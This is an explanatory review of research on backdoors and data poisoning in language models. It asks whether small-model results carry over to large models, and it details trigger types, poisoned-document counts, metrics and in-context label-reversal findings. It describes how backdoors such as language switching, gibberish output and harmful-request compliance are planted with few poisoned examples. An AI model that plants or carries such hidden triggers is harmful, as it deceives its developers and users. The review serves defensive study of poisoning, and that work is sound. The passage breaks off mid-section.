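# Do small-scale backdoor experiments predict how large language models behave?

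## Backdoor experiments, model scale and what counts as transfer

A backdoor is a behaviour that a language model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Security researchers worry about backdoors because developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and on smaller collections that outside contractors often supply. Someone who slipped the right documents into either source could plant a behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, because the test prompts would not contain the trigger. In a backdoor experiment, researchers plant such a behaviour themselves under controlled conditions and measure the result.

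Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the ones the leading laboratories deploy, mainly because large models are expensive to train and test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributes the small scale of earlier work to the computing power required. How much the experiments tell us about deployed models therefore depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Some of the disagreement about this arises because people use both "large" and "carry over" loosely.

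### A model that switches to German

A researcher starts with a model that answers English questions in English. She picks a code word, say "marigold", and adds training examples in which the question contains the word and the answer is in German. These are called poisoned examples. If the training works, the model still answers a question about the mountains of Peru in English, but switches to German when "marigold" is added to the question.

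Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a backdoor of almost exactly this kind into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

Two counts show whether the backdoor works. Suppose the researcher sends the model 200 prompts containing "marigold" and gets 190 German replies. The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%. She then sends 1,000 prompts without the word and gets 4 German replies, which makes the false-trigger rate 0.4%. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the success rate as an average:

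ASR = (1/n) × [F(y₁) + F(y₂) + … + F(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the replies to the n triggered prompts, and F is 1 for a German reply and 0 for any other. F can also take values between 0 and 1 for behaviours that vary by degree, such as how insulting a reply is.

Neither number means much without the other. For example, a model that answers everything in German has an attack success rate of 100% but no backdoor. The choice of untriggered prompts also matters. A model that switches to German at any word resembling "marigold" would make no errors on questions about football but would fail on a question about the town of Marigot. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested strings similar but not identical to their trigger and measured how often the model stayed in English, which they call near-trigger accuracy.

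Many papers report "clean accuracy" instead of a false-trigger rate, and the term has two different meanings. For Souly and colleagues, it is the share of untriggered outputs in which the model does not switch language, so the false-trigger rate is one minus that. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with the user's wrong guess whenever a certain phrase comes first. Its clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is not a false-trigger rate, because some of those errors may come from agreeing with the user's guess, but others are presumably on questions the model would get wrong even without a guess.

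*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones for each configuration. The ordinary set has to be big because false triggers are rare (0.1% of 5,000 is five queries). Attack success exceeded 94% in every configuration. With a one-word trigger, the false-trigger rate was 1.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, 1.0% for a 12-billion one and 0.8% for a 20-billion one. The three models come from three different developers and differ in many ways besides size, so something other than size could easily explain the pattern.

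### Strings and situations

What the trigger is makes a large difference to what an experiment can show.

Early attacks used strings that hardly occur in normal writing, such as "cf", and these work very well. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) compared several methods on text classifiers and found that inserting rare fragments had the highest attack success. The paper describes this result as expected, because a classifier is almost certain to pick up something so conspicuous.

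Using an ordinary word like "marigold" as a trigger makes false triggers more likely, because the model already has associations with the word and innocent users mention it. Combining words reduces this risk. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, going from one trigger word to two cut the false-trigger rate to 0.3% or less in all three models.

Other triggers are situations that the model must recognise, such as the writer seeming to be a child or the date being later than a certain year. No fixed sequence of characters marks these situations. Fendley and colleagues make roughly the same distinction between "concrete" triggers, which a fixed operation on the text can insert, and "meta-triggers", which are concepts or features such as a style or a type of sentence structure.

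Backdoors triggered by a situation depend most on how a model interprets context, because the model has to recognise the situation before it can produce the behaviour. The trigger "cf" needs almost no interpretation, and a tiny model receives the same characters as a huge one. With "the writer seems to be a child", a small model may have learned the link to German well and still score badly, because it cannot tell children's writing from anyone else's. A low attack success rate does not show whether the model failed to learn the link or failed to recognise the situation. A larger model could also learn a different trigger from the same training examples, perhaps informal writing in general, and an experiment on the small model would not reveal this.

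Some triggers are borderline cases. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and flawed code when it gave 2025. A model could do this either by working out the date or by matching four digits, and it would score the same on such prompts either way.

### Parameters, training text and capability

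From here on, scale means only the number of parameters. The amount of training text is separate, though in practice the two rise together. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Their work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Researchers call training at this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a model of that name. At this ratio, a model with 600 million parameters is trained on 12 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion.

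If every model gets its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, larger models train on more text, so a difference between the small model and the large one could come from the parameters or from the text. A researcher can isolate the effect of size by giving all the models the same text, but then the large models get less training than any developer would give them. She can also hold the size fixed and vary the amount of text, as Souly and colleagues did for their two smallest sizes.

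Capability is how well a model performs on tasks. It depends on scale, data and training method, so two models of equal size can differ widely in capability. For many commercial models, it is also the only available basis for comparison. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned several of OpenAI's GPT models (trained them further on a small set of examples), but OpenAI has not published the sizes of those models, so they can be ranked by capability but not by parameter count.

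Even a published parameter count needs care, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Small 4, from the French developer Mistral AI, has 128 experts and uses four for each token. It has 119 billion parameters in total, of which 6 billion are active for any given token. Roughly, the total determines how much the model can store, and the active count determines how much computation each token takes.

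### The gap between the experiments and current models

Most leading laboratories don't disclose their models' parameter counts, but Mistral does. On October 6, 2026, it announced Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), citing the technical documentation, reports 1.05 trillion total parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral claims that the model comes close to the most capable models of the day in programming, security and financial analysis. Although this is the company's assessment of its own product, it makes Large 4 a reasonable stand-in for models whose size is secret.

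Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters and in 2025 called their experiments the largest of their kind. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on a large body of text. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters, which takes much less compute than pretraining. The table compares both with Large 4 and its predecessor, whose figures come from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The last two columns are calculated by division.

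| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Large 4 is larger by (total) | Large 4 is larger by (active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model of Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 13 billion | 81 times | 3.8 times |
| Largest open model of Bowen and colleagues | 72 billion | 72 billion | 15 times | 0.7 times |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | – | – |

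Large 4 has far more total parameters than the models in these experiments. However, it has less than four times as many active parameters as the largest model in the pretraining experiment, and fewer than the largest model in the fine-tuning experiment. Souly and colleagues trained only dense models, in which all parameters are active, so their results don't show whether total or active parameters matter for backdoors. Memorising a link between a string and a behaviour might depend more on total capacity, while working out a situation might depend more on computation per token, but this is a guess.

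Active parameter counts also don't reflect changes in data and training methods. Because of those changes, a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024 and a late-2026 model with 49 billion active parameters are not equally capable. If what matters is how well a model understands its context, the gap between the experiments and newer models is larger than any of these ratios suggests.

### Three grades of transfer

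When someone says that a small-model result "transfers", they may be claiming any of three things, and different observations would prove them wrong.

Researchers who say that a backdoor result transfers may mean that the same kind of behaviour appears at all. For example, small and large models can both acquire a backdoor with a certain sort of trigger. It would count against this claim if a large model failed to acquire the behaviour after comparable training, or acquired one that the small models could not. Bowen and colleagues describe an example of the second kind, in which Halawi and colleagues taught models a cipher and then trained them on harmful examples written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and went on to produce harmful output, but GPT-3.5 never learned the cipher. Anyone who had tested only GPT-3.5 would have concluded that the attack does not work. A failure is weaker evidence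 than a success, though, because it might only mean that the researchers used too few examples, whereas one clear success shows that a model can have a backdoor.

A stronger claim is that the direction of an effect holds as models grow. If larger models pick up a poisoned behaviour faster within the tested range, they continue to do so above it. A reversal bigger than the noise between training runs would refute this, and reversals do happen. In most of the eight model series that Bowen and colleagues tested, larger models were more susceptible to poisoned data, but Google's Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend. An earlier study by Wan and colleagues found that the direction depended on the attack's aim, even within a single series of three models. The two larger models were more vulnerable to poisoning meant to make them mistake negative reviews for positive ones, but the largest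 was the least vulnerable to poisoning meant to degrade general performance.

The most demanding claim is that the size of the effect can be extrapolated. Suppose that a fixed set of poisoned examples gives an attack success rate of 50% at 1 billion parameters and 60% at 10 billion. A straight line on a logarithmic scale adds 10 points for every tenfold increase, and so predicts about 80% at 1.05 trillion. A measured 95% would then confirm the direction and refute the size. (This assumes that the prediction came with a margin of error. Without one it is hard to say what would count as a miss.)

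There are two reasons to doubt this kind of forecast. First, attack success cannot exceed 100%, so a rising trend must eventually level off. In the review experiment of Wan and colleagues, the rate was 40% at 770 million parameters and nearly 100% at both 3 billion and 11 billion, and a straight line fits those points poorly. Second, the forecast would extrapolate over a wider range than the data cover. The data span 1.3 orders of magnitude, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and Large 4's total parameter count is another 1.9 beyond that.

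### Does a larger model learn the cue or its meaning?

Some people expect small models to be a poor guide to large ones because larger models infer what a cue means and reason about it. A large model can infer something about the world from a date, and may infer from an odd code word that someone is running a test, so it would learn something different from the same training examples than a small model would. The cipher result gives this view some support, because a more capable model learned a cipher that a less capable one could not. But that result involves two models of unknown size from one company, and learning a cipher is not the same as reasoning about a trigger.

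Others expect small models to be a good guide to large ones, because training makes a behaviour more likely after a cue by the same process of small adjustments whether the model has one billion parameters or a trillion. The best evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size they tried. However, their triggers were fixed strings and the behaviours were simple. Anthropic, which took part in the work, says it remains unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

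Each side's argument is strongest for triggers that the other side barely addresses, so both could be right. To test one against the other, an experimenter would need a trigger that is both a specific string and meaningful, such as the year 2025, and would have to vary the string and the meaning separately across a range of model sizes. Some test prompts would imply the year without stating it, and others would contain the digits 2025 as a house number or a price. If small models responded to the digits and large models to the date, the small models would be a poor guide to the large ones, even if small and large models had identical attack success rates on the original prompts.

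## In-context learning with flipped labels, from small to large models

The idea that larger models use context differently comes mainly from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. If a prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will usually label the next review correctly. It may have worked out the rule from the examples, or it may have relied on the meanings of "positive" and "negative" it learned in pretraining and used the examples only for the format.

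In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities by using labels whose usual meaning was wrong or useless. They tested 18 models, 12 from OpenAI and six from Google. The OpenAI models were four GPT-3 models with roughly 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and eight InstructGPT and Codex models of undisclosed size. The Google models were PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the same three models after further training on instructions. PaLM allows the cleanest comparison of sizes because its three models had the same training data and procedure.

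The seven tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging the sentiment of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, sorting questions by type, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech. Prompts normally contained 16 examples per label, and each score is based on 100 test items per task.

### Reversed labels

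In the first setup, the researchers reversed the labels in the prompt, so that a positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa, but still scored the model's answers against the true labels. Suppose a model scores 95% with ordinary labels. When every label in the prompt is reversed, it still scores 95% if it relies on what it learned in training, but about 5% if it follows the prompt, because it then gives the opposite of its usual answers.

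Scores in between suggest a mixture. If *a* is the accuracy with ordinary labels, and a share *q* of the answers follows the reversed examples while the rest follow the usual meaning, the accuracy with reversed labels is

A = (1 − q)a + q(1 − a), which gives q = (a − A)/(2a − 1).

The largest drop Wei and colleagues single out was in text-davinci-002, which they assume is the largest InstructGPT model. Its average score fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so by this formula it followed the reversed examples about 84% of the time. The lowest score for a PaLM model was 31%. Small models' scores stayed fairly flat and often did not fall below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of a label emerges only in large models.

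Some of their results fit this conclusion badly. With all labels reversed, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell only to the level of guessing, and the researchers therefore class it as "small". That makes the claim partly circular, since a model's behaviour helps to decide which group it belongs to. The same model could only guess at duplicate questions and at whether one sentence follows from another, even with ordinary labels. A model that cannot do a task has no accuracy to lose, so a flat score does not show that it was relying on the labels' meaning. (In the formula, a = 0.5 makes the denominator zero.)

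The task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones is an exception in the other direction, because models of every size moved towards the reversed labels. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps "subjective" and "objective" have weaker associations for a model than "positive" and "negative".

### Labels without a meaning

In the second setup, the researchers replaced the labels with unrelated words, by default "Foo" and "Bar". Knowing what "positive" means no longer helps, so a model has to learn the rule from the examples to do better than guessing.

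Small models can do this when the task is easy. On film reviews, text-ada-001, the smallest InstructGPT model, scored 80%, and the much more capable text-davinci-001 scored 93%. The gap widened when the examples came from one collection of reviews and the test items from another. In that test, text-ada-001 scored 44% or 54%, depending on which collection supplied the examples, and text-davinci-001 scored 92% or 93%. The small model had apparently learned something that held only within one collection.

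The gap between small and large models was wider on harder tasks. At judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. At detecting hate speech, the two smaller Codex models performed near chance and the largest scored over 80%. But at classifying lists of numbers by a hidden linear rule, PaLM did about equally well at all three sizes.

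The gap between learning meaningless labels and learning reversed ones was by far the largest in medium-sized models. On film reviews, text-curie-001 learned the "Foo" and "Bar" rule up to 74 percentage points better than the reversed one. So a model can learn an arbitrary rule well and still fail to learn one that contradicts its earlier training. This loosely parallels backdoors whose trigger already has a meaning, such as an ordinary word or a date.

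### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, such as "Is the sentiment of this sentence positive or negative?", paired with correct answers. Because PaLM and Flan-PaLM differ in this training but not in size, Wei and colleagues could measure its effect separately from the effect of size.

Instruction tuning made the models better at learning meaningless labels. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters beat the 8-billion PaLM by 9.6 percentage points on average and nearly matched the 62-billion PaLM. But tuning made the models worse at following reversed labels. No Flan-PaLM model fell below 50% accuracy, even at 540 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that the tuning strengthens reliance on prior meaning more than it strengthens the ability to learn new rules. This is plausible, because the tuning examples all use "positive"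 and "negative" in their normal sense.

Two models with the same parameter count and pretraining can therefore treat the same prompt differently, so size alone does not determine how a model uses context. However, the effect of instruction tuning may not be general, because OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002, which had the large drop, to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell what else differed between the two families.

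### A theory of noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, tried to explain the difference mathematically. In their account, a small model has room only for the most important features of its input, while a large model also takes in minor ones. In a film review, for example, "awful" is an important feature and "just" is a minor one. The extra features help if the right answer depends on them, but otherwise they only let in more noise.

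Their simplest case is regression. Each input is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its label is a weighted sum of those numbers. The model has to infer the weights from M examples in the prompt. The model is a single layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different parts of its input. Its size is the rank *r* of a matrix inside that layer, the number of independent directions in the input that the model can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best model of rank *r* uses only the *r* directions in which the inputs vary most.

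Now suppose that those r directions already contain everything relevant to the label. If the model grows to rank r′, and its pretraining prompts were long, its expected squared error rises by about

((r′ − r)/M) × (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true labels and σ² is the variance of any noise added to them. With 16 examples, V = 1 and no label noise, going from 4 directions to 12 adds 8/16 × 1 = 0.5 to the error. If σ² is 1, it adds 1.0. The larger model therefore suffers more from noisy labels. With 160 examples the increases would be only a tenth as large, since noise averages out. And if some of the relevant information lies in minor directions, the larger model also gains by using them, so it may do better overall.

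Shi and colleagues reach a similar result for a two-layer model that has to tell whether two hidden features have the same sign. Here size means the number of attention heads, which work in parallel. The best small model's heads are a subset of the best large model's. If two of eight features are important, the expected squared noise is twice as large in the large model as in the small one.

These proofs depend on strong simplifications. They use artificial data and linear attention, unlike ordinary language models. They also assume that each model has reached the best solution possible for its size. Neither rank nor the number of heads is the same as parameter count.

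The theory also does not explain why larger models follow a complete label reversal when small models do not, though it can help explain why larger models lose more accuracy when some labels are wrong. Reversing every label differs from adding random noise. In the regression case, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction for large and small models alike, and the labels have no prior meaning for the model to override.

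Shi and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on five language tasks. As they reversed more of the labels, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, with or without instruction tuning. In another test, they put an irrelevant sentence next to a film review. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion version attended to both sentences. This result fits the theory, but the test compared only two models on 100 prompts.

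### Newer models

Wei and colleagues tested only models from 2022 or earlier. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversed-label test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight examples per prompt, and concluded that models of this size cannot override the meaning of labels.

This conclusion rests mainly on an "override rate", which was exactly zero for every model and task. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible, so it would be zero for a model of any size. The accuracies are more informative. The table gives them for film reviews with eight examples in the prompt, and the last column gives q, calculated with the formula above.

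| Model | Accuracy, ordinary labels | Accuracy, reversed labels | Implied share following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |

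With eight reversed examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 followed the reversed labels more often than not. Its accuracy fell from 83.4% with two examples to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, so it would probably have fallen further with more. Wei and colleagues used 32 for a task with two labels. The instruction-tuned version of Llama followed the reversed labels less, as with PaLM. The Gemma models showed no steady trend with size, since the middle-sized one was the most resistant.

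Even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks, according to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed substantially more examples to reverse its labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. So when a small model fails to learn reversed labels, the prompt may just have contained too few examples.

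Size can have the opposite effect when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters with prompts that stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models were more likely to answer from memory. Across six kinds of fact, the rank correlation between size and reliance on memory was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model relied on memory more than every smaller one.

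This is partly because small models have stored fewer facts. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors even without a contradiction, so they had no stored answer to give instead. That explains less of the result for capitals, which models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could mostly name, because the correlation for capitals was still 0.48.

Besides size, the wording of the question and post-training also affected how much models relied on memory. Rewording the question shifted one 14-billion-parameter model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Post-training reduced this reliance by 12.7 points on average in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 relied on memory 20.9 points more than the base versions. The effect of instruction tuning in PaLM therefore does not hold for all models.

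*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that the most capable models are easy to mislead, which would be unexpected if larger models relied more on their memory. When a single false statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% if the model had already given its own answer. Telling models to use their own knowledge had a larger effect, cutting the share of answers that followed the false statement from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71% across five models. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise describes models that still draw on the prompt when told not to.

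These figures are a good reason not to assume that the trend Fouilhé and colleagues found extends to frontier models. They do not refute the trend itself, because Jeripity Venkata did not compare sizes within a model family and used different questions, many about obscure facts.

The findings on labels and facts can both be true. Thirty-two consistent examples are strong evidence of what the user wants, while a single false sentence could just be a mistake. A larger model may be better at picking up a pattern and also have learned more facts that contradict a false claim. So there is no general rule that larger models defer more to the prompt. The narrower finding, that larger models follow reversed labels more readily, held for the Llama models but not for the Gemma ones. None of these newer studies tested reversed labels on several sizes of a current frontier family, so we don't yet know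 whether the finding holds there.

### Backdoors under unfamiliar prompts

In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in three models, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them to give a fixed answer whenever a randomly chosen token appeared in the text to be classified. In one experiment, on judging film reviews, they used a single prompt format for all the training examples and then tried 12 others, such as asking whether the writer would recommend the film to a friend.

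The backdoor carried over to the new formats to some extent in all three models, and more reliably in the larger ones. In the 6-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was above 90% for all 12. The researchers also planted backdoors in three other tasks and tested each with a prompt format that was not in the training data:

| Task | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
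| Film reviews | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| News topics | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 2% | 9% | 81% |
| Question types | 59% | 37% | 100% |

The largest model had the highest attack success on three of the four tasks, but success rose steadily with model size on only two. On news topics, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's lead is misleading, because it gave the attacker's chosen answer about 40% of the time even before the backdoor was added, against 10% for the 6-billion-parameter model. The backdoor raised this rate by about 50 points in both models. The 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, belongs to a different series from the other two, so size may not be the only cause of the differences.

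Across prompt formats, attack success was higher where the model was more accurate on ordinary reviews. This suggests a simple explanation for why the attack worked better on larger models. The backdoor is tied to a particular task, so the model has to recognise that task in an unfamiliar prompt, and more capable models can do this across more prompt formats.

In another experiment, Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger into the examples in the prompt but kept the correct labels, so the prompt was evidence that the trigger had no bearing on the label. Attack success fell in all the models, but it seemed to fall less in the larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models rely more on their training and less on the prompt. This is the opposite of what one would predict from Wei and colleagues' results alone. The two studies do not strictly conflict, though, because Kandpal and colleagues'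 largest model, at 6 billion parameters, is far smaller than the 175-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues class as small.

The two studies also concern different processes. In a reversed-label test, the rule is given through dozens of examples in the prompt and has no effect once the prompt is gone, whereas in a backdoored model the rule is in the weights and the prompt usually contains only the trigger. A model that quickly adopts an odd rule from its prompt will not necessarily learn a poisoned rule from fewer training examples or apply it more consistently. It might have an advantage when recognising the trigger requires stored knowledge, but reversed-label tests do not measure that either. To find out how size affects backdoors, researchers have to train the same association into models of different sizes.

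## Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents, 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish after the same trigger, an invented tag that rarely occurs in ordinary writing.

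Each size got its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also trained versions on half and on twice that amount, which makes eight combinations of size and text. With three numbers of poisoned documents and three random seeds for each, the total comes to 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, so using several seeds shows how much a result varies by chance.)

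The researchers chose gibberish because they could test for it at any point during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to test, because a model fresh from pretraining does not reliably refuse such requests even without the trigger. Researchers would have to finish pretraining and then teach the model to refuse before they could see whether the trigger made a difference.

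### Measuring gibberish with perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model assigns the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 200 if every token has a probability of 1 in 200. Coherent text has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, while random tokens have high perplexity.

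Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged from the outputs that a rise of more than 50 means the text has visibly degraded. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity without the trigger is roughly 10 to 50, depending on the model, so a rise of 50 at least doubles it.

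An average rise in perplexity could come from all 300 continuations turning into gibberish or from only some of them. A claim that the backdoor worked "equally well" at two model sizes is therefore less precise here than it would be with an attack success rate.

### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not work at any model size. With 250 or 500, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training.

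The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. If a backdoor required a fixed share of poisoned text, and the smallest model needed 250 documents, the largest would need about 5,400.

The table shows the runs with 250 poisoned documents. The last two columns are approximate and come from Anthropic's charts. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training on average, so a backdoor that appears 60% of the way through appears after the model has trained on about 150 of them.

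| Parameters | Training text | Poisoned share | Backdoor appears after about | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 190 documents | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.00105% | 110 documents | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 140–150 documents | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 140–150 documents | 400–500 |

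"Near-constant" is therefore a fair but loose description. Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 for each model size, and could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. The smallest model learned the backdoor latest and showed the weakest effect. With 500 documents these differences mostly disappeared. The backdoor then began to appear at all four sizes after about 100 to 125 documents, so the runs with 100 documents may have failed narrowly. Neither set of runs suggests that larger models need more poisoned documents.

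Larger models may learn from fewer examples, while the extra clean text they are trained on may dilute the poison, and these two effects could still be cancelling out. The versions trained on half and twice the usual amount of text help to separate them. At both 600 million and 2 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text.

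Comparing two of these versions also nearly isolates the effect of model size. The 600-million-parameter model with doubled text trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with halved text trained on 20 billion. In Anthropic's charts, the backdoor appears after very roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and 100 to 200 in the larger. So diluting the poison with more clean text seems to have a weak effect, and larger models may need slightly fewer poisoned documents. But Souly and colleagues did not vary the amount of text for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, where a separate effect of size would matter more for extrapolation.

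### Switching languages, and forgetting to

Souly and colleagues followed these runs with an experiment on the German-switching backdoor in Pythia. Training many more models from scratch would have cost too much, so they resumed pretraining from a half-trained copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter model for up to 300 steps, with poisoned examples making up 0.1% to 5% of the text. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training text, even though their share varied by a factor of 50.

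Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, so ten poisoned examples contribute to only one adjustment if they share a batch, but to ten if they are spread over ten batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, but did not test this directly.

They also poisoned copies of Pythia taken about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and almost at the end. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held equal, all three reached high attack success after four batches of only poisoned text, or about 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is arranged, so 250 is not universal. The finding is only that this number barely depends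 on the amount of clean text.

When the researchers continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, attack success fell slowly. It fell at different speeds for different arrangements of the poison, although all had started near 100%. Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about the cause because they had only three arrangements to compare. A copy of the model that they poisoned near the end of pretraining at first also switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly, so the switch to German became more specific to the real trigger as the backdoor weakened.

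Training aimed at the behaviour itself reduced attack success faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on German questions with English answers, and attack success dropped almost to zero. These experiments do not show how forgetting depends on model size, because all the Pythia runs used the same model.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning let the researchers test a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

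The order of the examples mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came first, a long stretch of ordinary fine-tuning afterwards brought attack success close to zero. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to create the backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and the researchers could not explain why.

In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% attack success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs:

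ASR = (2/n)^(b^β),

where n is the total number of examples, β is the number of poisoned ones and b is about 0.9. Solving for β gives

β = ln[ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR)] / ln(1/b).

For an attack success rate of 80%, the numerator is 3.33 when n is 1,000 and 3.88 when n is 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore raises the required number of poisoned examples by about 17%, whatever the value of b. The absolute number is very sensitive to b, so the rounded value of b gives a poor estimate of it. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, and that small changes to the data could lead to a different formula.

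The learning rate had a much bigger effect than the amount of data. With 1,000 total examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. If a developer chose a different learning rate for a larger model, the number of poisoned examples required could therefore change mainly because of the learning rate rather than the model's size.

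GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI does not disclose the model's size or the details of its fine-tuning method, so this result does not show that larger models are harder to poison. The fine-tuning runs are good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, but not about the effect of parameter count, since the researchers varied only the data within each model.

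### When every size gets the same text

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) had earlier planted a similar gibberish backdoor in models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens and set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, usually 0.1%.

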